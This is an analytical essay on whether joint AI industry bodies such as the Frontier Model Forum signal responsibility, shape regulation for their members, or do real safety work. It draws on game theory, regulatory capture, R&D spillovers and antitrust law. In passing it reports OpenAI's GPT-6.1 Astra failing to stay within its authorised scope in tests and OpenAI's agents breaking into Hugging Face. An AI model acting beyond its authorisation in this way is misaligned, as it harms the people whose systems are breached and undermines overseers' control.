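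A second audience can also make a conversation less honest. Farrell and Gibbons mention summit meetings, where publishing every negotiating statement might leave only posturing. The Forum's members may likewise be more candid about threats in confidential exchanges than in anything the Forum publishes. Full transparency might make those exchanges less honest, but they cannot serve as a signal to the public while they stay confidential.

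Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* tested the theory in a laboratory. Adding a second audience changed how senders communicated, and senders conveyed more information in games where the theory allows for honesty than in games where it does not. The results give some support to the mechanism, but AI companies have more than two audiences and deal with them for years.

Talk between rivals works differently, and it may be the best use of a joint body's meetings. In an example from Dean's notes, villagers can catch something only if all of them hunt, in which case each gains 1. Each knows only his own cost of hunting, which may be a little more than 1. Without talk nobody hunts, because each doubts that all the others will turn up. If they first announce "yes" or "no" and hunt only after a unanimous "yes", everyone whose cost is at most 1 can honestly say "yes". AI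 developers could similarly use a joint body to find out whether each would slow down if the others did. But a villager gains nothing from a false "yes", whereas a developer that promised to slow down and kept training might gain a lead. A slowdown would therefore also require some way for developers to check on one another.

### How the companies' acts compare

The acts that companies offer as evidence of responsibility differ widely in what they cost and in how much outsiders can check.

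| Act | Cost to a careful firm | Would a careless firm pay more? | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining a joint body | Very small | Hardly | Membership, but little of what follows from it |
| Publishing a safety framework | Small | Only if someone punishes breaches | The text and any changes to it |
| Admitting embedded evaluators | Moderate: staff time and some secrecy | Yes, if the evaluators are independent | What the evaluators may publish |
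| Withholding a finished model | Large: lost sales | Usually, unless release would be bad for business anyway | That the model is not on sale, but not why |
| Delaying training | Large: lost time | Usually | Very little without inside access |

Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, KTVU reported, more than 160,000 times its likely yearly dues to the Forum. The admission conditions ought to be a greater burden on a careless firm than the dues, but there is no penalty for slackening later, so the firm could create the required safety reviews on paper and ignore them.

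Membership is such a weak signal that signalling alone poorly explains why a careful firm would join. A firm that can prove its care at a cost of 4 ends up with 6. If it instead relied on a label shared with careless rivals, the public would trust the whole group only moderately, and if that trust were worth 5, the firm would end up with 4 after the joining cost of 1. It could do both, but the label adds nothing once people can tell the firms apart. A careful firm that stays in the Forum probably wants something else from it, such as useful safety work or influence over law. Signalling better explains why a firm that would look bad on its own would join.

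A published safety framework is a public commitment, but the company can still rewrite it. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its framework and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. The criticism did not prevent a record share sale nine months later. Still, critics could object to the change only because Anthropic had published the earlier version, so even a framework that a company can rewrite makes the company somewhat easier to check on.

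Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access like its employees'. The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting them and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Admitting them comes closest to the costs of 4 and 15 in the example, because a careful firm loses some time and secrecy while a careless one risks exposure. But if the company chooses the evaluators, pays them, and can dismiss them or vet what they publish, the careless firm's cost might fall from 15 to 6, and it would then admit them too.

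METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, is a partial example. Working under contract, it reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed the company's staff, KTVU reported, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. The finding counts in favour of the review because it was awkward for a company calling for a slower pace, though investors may have liked it.

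Amodei has also proposed legally requiring companies to admit embedded evaluators. If Anthropic admitted them only to stand out, it would lose that distinction once its rivals had to admit them too. The proposal is therefore some evidence that Anthropic is not merely signalling, unless the requirement would burden its rivals more than Anthropic.

#### Withheld models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page document on the safety of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public because it could carry out cyberattacks. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare before other developers had similar models. The restriction was public, and Anthropic gave up the revenue from a general release. A careful firm should be more willing to do this than a careless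 one, because it places some value on preventing attacks. But a company's claim that its product is "too dangerous to release" is also flattering, and outsiders could not easily rule out other reasons for the limited release, such as a shortage of computing power.

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, KTVU reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This decision is harder to read as advertising, since a model that disobeys instructions is unlikely to impress many investors. But it is a weaker signal of responsibility in another respect, because a careless company might also have withheld the model to protect its business. OpenAI's agents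 had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and a similar attack by a product on public sale could have led to lawsuits and driven away customers.

#### A delay in training

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its stock market debut, Anthropic said it had postponed pre-training its next model (the first and longest stage of training) from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Mathur wrote in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, and would wait 14 days after training each model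 that advanced the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones.

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. If the gap were three months, the delay would use up half of it. If no incident forced the delay, it is also a better signal of responsibility than stopping after an accident, when a company may only be repairing the damage.

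But this is Anthropic's own account, and a delay is very hard to check from outside. Training runs can start late for ordinary reasons, such as late chip deliveries or unfinished data, and a company that was late anyway could call it caution. The transfer of staff is harder to fake, because hundreds of employees would know if it had not happened. Announcing the delay after the listing also reduced its cost to Anthropic. If the company had announced it earlier and buyers had paid even 1% less for the shares, it would have raised about $800 million less. By 30 November it already had the money, although a falling share price could still hurt its staff and early investors.

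The companies made these decisions themselves, and the Forum required none of them. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February, then postponed training in November even though it no longer had one. Whether a company has made a promise may therefore be a poor guide to its conduct.

### Can cheap statements bind?

Defenders of joint bodies can reply that companies can rarely lie in public without risk, because they have reputations to lose, employees who know the facts, and laws to obey. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this middle case, between cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and verifiable disclosure, where lying is impossible.

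Suppose a careless developer would gain 10 units of trust by falsely claiming that it tests every model before release, and would lose 30 if someone exposed the lie. If the chance of exposure is 40%, its expected loss is 12, so it will not make the claim. If the chance is 20%, its expected loss is 6, so it will lie. Whether such a statement constrains a developer therefore depends mainly on whether anyone can find out that it is false.

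Precise statements are better signals of responsibility than vague ones. Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise of "safe and responsible development", the phrase in the Forum's launch announcement, because any conduct short of disaster might be consistent with it. If a company states that it ran a particular test on a particular model before a particular date, its engineers know whether that is true.

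If one member's false claim would embarrass all of them, each has a reason to want the others to be honest. But each also has a reason to keep quiet about a breach, because exposing it would damage the whole group. And a member that bears only a sixth of the damage to the group's reputation will protect that reputation less carefully than its own.

Employees may be the strongest of these checks. They can see whether a company follows its framework, and a public commitment gives them something to cite when arguing with their managers. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is a good example, if its researchers' objections did halt the rollout. But many employees own shares, so a delay that lowers the share price costs them money.

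Besides punishing individual liars, laws against deception could lead developers to publish their test results even if no law requires them to. Sobel describes what happens when a sender can stay silent but cannot lie. Suppose everyone knows that five developers have taken the same test. The developer with the best result publishes it. The second-best then publishes too, so that nobody mistakes it for one of the worse ones. The third and fourth follow for the same reason, leaving only the worst silent. The public then knows how all five did, because it can infer that the silent developer did worst.

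This works only if people know that each company has a result, agree on what a good result is, and expect that a false report is likely to be penalized. Consumer-protection and securities laws are better suited to punishing false statements of fact than failures to carry out stated intentions. Since Anthropic's listing, public shareholders could also sue if its account of why it delayed training were materially false, which makes that account a little more believable than it would have been a month earlier.

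A joint body could supply the missing conditions by choosing a common test and having every member publish its results in the same form. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI could do part of this, since its planned benchmarks concern the companies' public safety commitments. The value of those benchmarks would depend largely on whether the results named each company. If they did, a member that fell short would have to publish a bad score or visibly withhold it, whereas an average alone would not show which members were careless.

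## The view that joint safety bodies shape rules to suit their members

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of two of the Forum's founding members asked for limits on their own industry, which companies trying to head off regulation would be unlikely to do. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that Congress require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and let the government block training or releases. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it ..." he wrote. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued the same day for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

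Critics can answer that these companies do want a law, but only one that costs them little and their competitors a lot, and that joint safety bodies help them write it. Maxwell and colleagues model any law as a cost to firms, but on the critics' view a large firm can be better off with a law than without one. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, the columnist Carney (2026) argued that the industry had no need to capture AI rules because big business had created them.

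The requests do not prove that the companies prefer a law to no law. Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A firm that expects a law anyway does better to support it, because supporters get to help draft it.

People often call this regulatory capture, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines it as "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". That would cover a patients' group that wins a stricter law on drugs. A narrower meaning is more useful here, in which an industry captures regulation when its own efforts shift the rules away from the public interest and towards its own interests.

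### Why established firms ask for regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and design it for their own benefit. He listed four things an industry can seek from the state: money, control over the entry of new competitors, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. States where farmers owned many trucks tended to allow heavier ones, so the limits seem to have reflected political influence as well as what the roads could bear.

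Airlines are the standard example of control over entry to a market. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided what routes American airlines could fly, approved no new trunk carriers (major long-distance airlines) in 40 years, according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026).

The public tolerates such rules because its losses are spread thinly. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million people $3 a year and earns each of five large firms $50 million. The public loses $300 million and the firms gain $250 million, so the rule does more harm than good. But few people will write to a senator over $3, whereas each firm can afford a team of lobbyists. A joint body also makes it easier for the firms to organise, since each might otherwise leave the work to the others. The Forum appears to have spent almost nothing on lobbying, though, so its members would have to do the lobbying.

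Requiring a licence to release AI models would control entry to the market. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs his council on science and technology, said in March 2026 that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models". He also acknowledged that its motive might be ideological rather than a wish to keep out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group.

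The wider technology industry's record gives Stigler's theory less support. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. It also lists schools, health care, lawyers and media companies among the groups that would try to influence such a regulator alongside AI developers. But this history is weak evidence about companies that now ask openly for binding rules.

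### How a costly rule can pay for itself

A rule can benefit a firm even if the firm has to obey it. Steven Salop and David Scheffman, in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), pointed out that a firm can gain by raising its competitors' costs more than its own. A firm that cuts prices to drive out rivals loses money first and may never recover it. If it raises their costs instead, they immediately sell less or charge more, and the firm can raise its own prices even if no rival closes.

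Suppose that complying with an AI safety law costs every developer $50 million a year, because each needs the same lawyers, testers and secure computers. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning $50 billion and 25% for one earning $200 million. If the smaller firms' higher costs let the large developer raise its prices by slightly more than 0.1% without losing customers, it will profit from the law.

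The large developer would find it harder to recover the money by taking customers. If it keeps 20 cents of every additional dollar of sales as profit, it needs another $250 million in sales to recover $50 million. If one firm with $200 million in sales closed and all its customers moved to the large developer, the developer would gain only $40 million in profit, so driving out a single startup would not be worthwhile. The motive is stronger if there are many small competitors, or if their competition keeps prices down.

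Lawmakers can exempt small firms. With a threshold of $500 million in revenue, a firm earning $200 million pays nothing, but one earning $600 million still pays about 8%.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | With a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 25% | 0 |
| $490 million | 10.2% | 0 |
| $600 million | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| $50 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The threshold moves the burden from the smallest firms to those about to become serious competitors. At the same 20% margin, a firm with revenue just below $500 million makes a profit of about $100 million. Once it crosses the threshold, it has to pay the $50 million and will not make $100 million again until its revenue reaches $750 million. A firm that doubts it can grow that far might prefer to stay small or sell itself to a larger developer. Lawmakers could soften this effect by phasing in the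 duties as revenue grows.

A joint body could widen the gap between members and outsiders. If its members have already paid for the tests in its guidance, a law that copies the guidance costs them almost nothing extra, while a developer outside pays the full $50 million. But the same gap opens whenever a law makes careless firms do what careful ones already do. Telling the two cases apart depends on whether the tests reduce the danger and whether a cheaper test would work as well.

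### Who supplies the expertise

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, rather than pressuring or persuading anyone. Legislators have far less time and staff than they need. Lobbyists give them information, political intelligence and labour, which let them do much more about the issues they get help on without changing their opinions.

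Suppose a senator wants an AI safety law and has one adviser who can spend ten hours a week on it. Drafting a bill from scratch would take 300 hours, or 30 weeks. If a developer supplies a finished text that takes 20 hours to check, the senator can introduce a bill in two weeks. The senator is sincere throughout, but the bill uses the developer's definitions.

Something close to this happened in autumn 2026, when the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, explained that policymakers had wanted to see its published proposals as a bill. The company drafted the text and shared it with a few congressional offices already working on the subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic had offered such a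 text as a template or anchor.

AI policy may depend on this kind of help more than policy in most other fields. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf, whom *Law Proofing the Future* cites, argues that AI is prone to capture because innovation is rapid, officials know relatively little and resources are concentrated in a few companies. Officials who recognise that they don't understand a technology will ask those who do. A joint body can make the answer more persuasive, because officials who distrust one developer's draft may take an agreement among six rivals for a neutral finding.

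The most direct study of industry influence on American AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts about which outcomes would amount to capture, which companies influence policy and how they do it. The table lists the channels the experts named most often. The experts were discussing the industry as a whole, and the last column is this report's application of their answers to the Forum.

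| Channel | What it means | Experts who named it | Where the Forum might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems get attention | 15 of 17 | Its focus on biological, nuclear and cyber threats |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and making the case to officials | 13 | Comments to agencies and testimony to Congress |
| Academic capture | Influence over researchers through money or jobs | 10 | The AI Safety Fund's grants |
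| Information management | Controlling what outsiders learn | 9 | Confidential exchanges between members |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials' deference to prestigious people and firms | 7 | Technical positions that the leading developers share |
| Media capture | Influence over news coverage | 7 | Joint announcements |

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasizes some goals. Sacks instead worries that it will lead to heavy regulation that only large firms can bear. So people who agree that AI companies are capturing policy may want opposite remedies.

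The interviews gathered informed opinions about how influence works but did not measure its effects. Even if seventeen people agree that companies set the agenda, that does not show that a particular rule would otherwise have been different. The interviews also took place before the companies asked for binding law in 2026.

Still, the worry about lopsided regulation has held up. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that rules for a few frontier developers may be necessary, but argue that such rules don't address market concentration or corporate surveillance. They want a new agency that would require safety tests, promote competition and protect data. A joint body of large technology companies has no obvious reason to put competition on its agenda.

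The AI Safety Fund supports outside researchers, and the government badly needs experts who don't work for a developer. But a researcher who hopes for another grant has some reason not to annoy the companies that provide part of the money.

### Moral and commercial allies

The economist Bruce Yandle described another route in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups never had to meet. Their interests differed on the details, since bootleggers wanted a ban on legal sales but not police who would catch them.

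In AI, the Baptists are people who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are large developers who would like fewer competitors. A joint safety body includes both, because its staff may care deeply about safety while the companies that pay them also have commercial interests.

By late 2026 the alliance between safety advocates and AI companies was badly strained. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that advocates were "viscerally angry" about the draft, which they said would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. After Amodei published his proposals in November, safety experts argued that the proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown,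 Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). The technology writer Jasmine Sun told the podcast ChinaTalk that the American left had long distrusted safety advocates as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies, but that the left and the advocates had now formed a coalition.

Opponents of regulation have a similar alliance. Some people support open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, because they believe a few companies should not control the technology. Nvidia profits from these models because it sells chips to people who run them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was promoting open models in Washington partly for Nvidia's commercial reasons, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. So a commercial ally is a reason to read a proposal closely, but it doesn't show that the proposal is bad.

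### The charge against Anthropic

Sacks has made this accusation most persistently. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). After Amodei's essay of November 2026, he wrote that the company's rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single model family. He added that the rules would not work at all for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are adopting.

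His remark about model families matters because a law can impose costs on each model as well as each firm. If testing a model costs $5 million, a developer with three models pays $15 million. A company that has adapted 40 small models for different customers pays $200 million, although each of them might be far less dangerous than any of the developer's three.

Sacks's most specific complaint was about the draft's threshold for a frontier model, which was 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) in training. He said that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He estimated that training leading models takes roughly 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the threshold, according to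 EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A startup that used 10²⁴ operations for its largest model and tripled the amount every year would cross the threshold in just over two years.

He also thought that a startup adapting someone else's open-weight model of that size "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime", though this was his inference about how the rules would apply. If he is right, the burden would be severe, because adapting a model can cost a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. The quotation appears in a Korean commentary from OhmyNews, *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, whose title asks whether Amodei's real aim is to kill off competitors.

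The threshold at which a speed limit applies also affects which developers it would protect. Suppose a leading developer is three months ahead and the law requires a 90-day wait before a new model may help build the next. If the wait applies only to models at the frontier, the follower doesn't have to wait and can close the gap within one generation. If it applies to every model above a low threshold, the follower waits too and the leader stays three months ahead. A developer that sincerely wanted to slow the frontier would lose little by accepting the higher threshold, unless it thought models between the two thresholds were dangerous too.

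Critics disagree about whether Anthropic is the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race whose pace Amodei wanted to limit. The Korean commentary noted that his second essay followed the release of Google's Gemini 4, which some people rated above Claude, and raised the suspicion that he was trying to hold back a competitor that was catching up. Because a company can gain from a general slowdown whether it is ahead or under pressure, critics could find a selfish motive in either case, and the timing is weak evidence of one.

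Supporters of open-weight models add that some rules are easy for a closed developer to follow but impossible for an open one. A company that runs its model on its own computers can cut off a dangerous customer or shut the model down, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, claims that Anthropic casts suspicion on open-weight models because its business depends on keeping its own models closed and expensive. Anthropic does have that interest, but Wilcox does not address the fact that a model that can help someone build a weapon is more dangerous if nobody can recall it.

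Sacks has also attacked the idea behind the planned Standards Authority. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which is openly hostile to Anthropic, reports that before the founders decided to go ahead without federal oversight, he called "self-regulatory" a "total fig leaf" for a new agency that would report to the government and approve models before release. Both that article and Fortune (2026) report that he called it a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the queues at an American driving-licence office. This objection doesn't apply to a body with no government power to approve anything. Such a body could shut competitors out only if large customers, insurers or a later law required its approval.

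Sacks has interests of his own, and Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the question of hypocrisy because he and others on the White House AI policy team came from wealthy Silicon Valley technology circles. Those interests don't determine whether his calculation about fixed costs is correct.

The complaint that Anthropic's draft covered too many developers and the safety advocates' complaint that it was too weak could both be true. A low threshold combined with weak duties would create paperwork for many small firms while barely restraining the largest, which is what a firm trying to raise its rivals' costs would want. But a company might also write such a bill because it was trying to draft something Congress might pass.

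### The developers' replies

Anthropic has pointed to the exemptions for smaller developers in laws it has supported. Such exemptions answer most of the objection about fixed costs, as long as the law covers only frontier developers. Frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and only five to ten American firms make them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A company that spends $500 million on one model can probably afford another $50 million for safety, and the cost of the model keeps out many more competitors than the cost of safety does.

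This reply is weaker for firms that adapt models, because they never had to pay for the original training. A legislature could exempt them unless they add a large amount of computing. The reply is also weaker where small models are dangerous. Safety advocates have long pointed out this risk, especially for models that people can download and strip of safeguards. A revenue threshold spares firms that cannot afford the rules, while a computing threshold tries to catch models that might do harm, so lawmakers have to choose between these aims when a small firm has a dangerous model.

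The FRONTIER Act reserves its full licensing scheme for developers with very large revenue and AI spending, but Mowshowitz reported that some critics would not be satisfied by any threshold, because a regulator could later lower it. He replied that a bill cannot deal with catastrophic risks and also let anyone publish any open model, whatever the government decides. That seems right, but it doesn't remove the fear that a regulator influenced by large developers would move the thresholds to suit them. Congress could write the thresholds into the statute, but it would then have to pass another law when they go out of date.

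Amodei has also opposed two policies that a company shaping the rules for itself might seek. He wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He added that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. These statements count in his favour, because state laws and lawsuits are likely to cost Anthropic more than most startups. They count for less if the company's lobbyists ask for different things in private, as Sacks alleges.

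Developers also reply that nobody else knows enough. Few critics would dispute that a regulator that refused to listen to them would write worse rules, perhaps requiring tests that measure nothing. But the government can listen to developers without depending on them if it can check what they say. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If developers finished three models a month and CAISI could test only one, the other two would reach the public without a completed evaluation. The institute added that, with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private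 assessors. Wei and colleagues also recommended building technical expertise in government and civil society, along with independent sources of funding.

### Has anyone shown capture?

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained that scholars and commentators often allege capture on thin evidence. They wanted anyone making the charge to show that:

1. there is a public interest, stated clearly enough that others could dispute it;
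2. policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. the industry acted to bring about the move, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Most accusations of regulatory capture in AI fail because the accuser never says what the public interest is. If it is mainly low prices and open competition, a rule that discourages open-weight models works against it, but if it is mainly preventing engineered pandemics, the same rule might serve it. A usable standard would have to include both aims, for example by asking whether a rule reduces the chance of disaster with the least harm to competition.

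Anthropic's draft bill meets only part of the test. There was industry action, because the company wrote the bill, circulated it and wanted Congress to act on it. But VandeHei and Allen noted that the companies' campaign had led to no new federal law by 2 December, so there was no policy change for that action to have caused. Anthropic also agreed to revise the text after the backlash, which suggests that outsiders can still influence what it asks for.

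The Forum's briefs might push future rules towards practices that its members already follow, but none of the evidence shows that a brief has led a regulator to weaken a rule or burden non-members.

The best candidate for a case of this is an executive order that Trump dropped in May 2026. It would have set up a voluntary government review of frontier models, lasting up to 90 days before release. According to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, the White House had already invited the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to the signing. Then Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI spoke to Trump, Sacks told officials that the order was "unnecessary", and the White House cancelled the ceremony. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, also attributed the reversal to the industry.

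Policy changed after industry leaders acted. That timing is good evidence that they caused the change, though Trump also said he disliked certain aspects of the order. Whether the public lost depends on how much a voluntary review would have found. But the case hardly supports the claim that joint bodies write rules to burden competitors, and it looks more like what Wei's experts feared than what Sacks fears. The industry figures acted as individuals, only Zuckerberg's company belonged to the Forum, and the result was less regulation rather than a barrier to entry.

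Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where the industry has reduced the value of rules that still do some good. Suppose a sound AI law would have a net benefit to the public of 100, and developers bent it until the benefit was 60. The public would have lost 40, but repealing the law would lose the remaining 60 too. Weak capture is therefore a reason to amend a law, for instance by raising a threshold or paying for independent testers. Sacks's case against having the rules at all requires strong capture, where the harm to competition exceeds the benefit to safety. He has given a plausible reason for the harm, but has not estimated the harm or the benefit.

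## The view that joint safety bodies do real safety work, and the Forum's record

Even if large developers influence some rules in their own favour, the public may benefit overall if their joint work makes AI much safer. Defenders of the Forum say it does. A company working alone sees only the attacks on its own models, and someone who tricks one company's model into helping with a cyberattack can try the same trick on the others. The companies also need a common way to describe such dangers before they can compare them, and it makes little sense for six of them to build the same test separately.

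In its annual report, the Frontier Model Forum claims progress on guidance for managing the worst risks, funding for outside researchers, and an agreement under which members warn one another about threats. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, explains why such warnings need a formal institution. Companies stop sharing if they fear it will expose them to penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage, so somebody has to settle what they share and what the recipients may do with it.

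### When rivals do more research together

Some safety work is worth paying for only if several companies share the cost. Suppose a test for a dangerous capability costs $10 million to build and is worth $4 million to each of six developers. None will build it alone, but if they split the cost equally, each pays about $1.7 million and comes out about $2.3 million ahead. Each would still prefer the other five to pay, so the group needs a way to collect the money.

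Most research, though, benefits a company enough that it will do some anyway. Cooperation can then increase or reduce the amount. The standard model comes from *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988), by the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin. Two firms sell the same product. Each decides how much research to do to lower its costs, and then how much to produce. A share of each firm's results, the spillover, reaches the other firm without payment. If the spillover is 0.8, research that cuts one firm's unit cost by 10 also cuts its rival's by 8.

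Firm A's research lowers its own costs, which lets it take sales from firm B, but the spillover also lowers B's costs and helps B sell more. In the model, a cut in B's costs changes B's sales by twice as much as an equal cut in A's costs, so B gains from A's research if the spillover is greater than one half and loses if it is smaller.

If the firms choose their research together to maximise their combined profit, but still compete for customers, each takes account of how its research affects the other, which it would otherwise ignore. That effect is a benefit when the spillover exceeds one half, so both firms do more research than they would separately, and a harm when the spillover is below one half, so both do less.

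In the table's example, the price starts at 200 and falls by 1 for each unit the firms sell. Each firm's unit cost starts at 100, and cutting it by x through its own research costs the firm x².

| Spillover | Cost cut from each firm's own research, if they compete | The same, if they choose research together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26.3 | 15.9 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 0.8 | 17.5 | 31.3 |

With a spillover of 0.8, customers benefit from the cooperation too, because lower costs lead the firms to sell 104 units in total instead of 88. But if the firms also agreed on how much to sell, they would sell only 84 and charge more, despite doing even more research.

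The case for cooperation may apply well to safety knowledge. A technique that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others, and a company can describe it to a rival in an email. Safety research may also win few customers. If company A's research takes no sales from company B, the threshold of one half no longer applies, because B gains from any spillover. And when one company has an accident, customers and legislators may blame the whole industry, so each company has some interest in the others' safety.

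Companies have good reason to keep safety research secret when it also improves their products. For example, a company that learns to block questions about weapons without refusing harmless questions about medicine makes its AI both safer and more pleasant to use. Little of this research spills over to rivals, and in the economic model a pact between rivals would then lead both to do less of it. Much of the most valuable safety research may be of this kind, since few customers want an AI that ignores instructions. A joint body should therefore do better with warnings, tests and definitions than with training methods, and those do make up most of the Forum's output.

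The firms in the model, however, agree on how much research to do, whereas the Forum's members mostly share results. In the example, raising the spillover from 0.2 to 0.8 without any agreement on research reduces each firm's own research from 26.3 to 17.5. Including what it receives from the other, each firm still gets the same total cost cut, 31.6, and spends less than half as much to get it. This saves money but doesn't produce any more safety. If the firms also chose their research together, the total would rise to 56.3. On this reasoning, the defenders' claim that a joint body increases safety work depends on members committing money or staff through it.

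### What antitrust law allows

In the model, competition between the firms protects customers, and antitrust law is supposed to preserve that competition. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those that fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it.

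Under antitrust law, a safety rationale does not generally excuse a restraint on competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. One antitrust expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited this case to argue that enforcers may not offset a loss of competition with gains of another kind. Another warned of a long history of industry collaborations that set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

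Some safety measures work only if every leading company adopts them. Suppose three developers have equally capable models and want to restrict them to trusted partners for a few months so that foreign laboratories can't copy them. If one developer sells its model openly, the foreign laboratories can copy that one, and the other two achieve little by restricting theirs. An agreement among all three would work, but it would also keep a product off the market, as a cartel might. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that a court might treat such an agreement as an automatic violation of antitrust law.

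Warning a rival about a flaw is much safer legally. In a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that well-designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise concerns, as opposed to sharing prices, output or strategic plans, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. But that statement was about ordinary cyberattacks, and in December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

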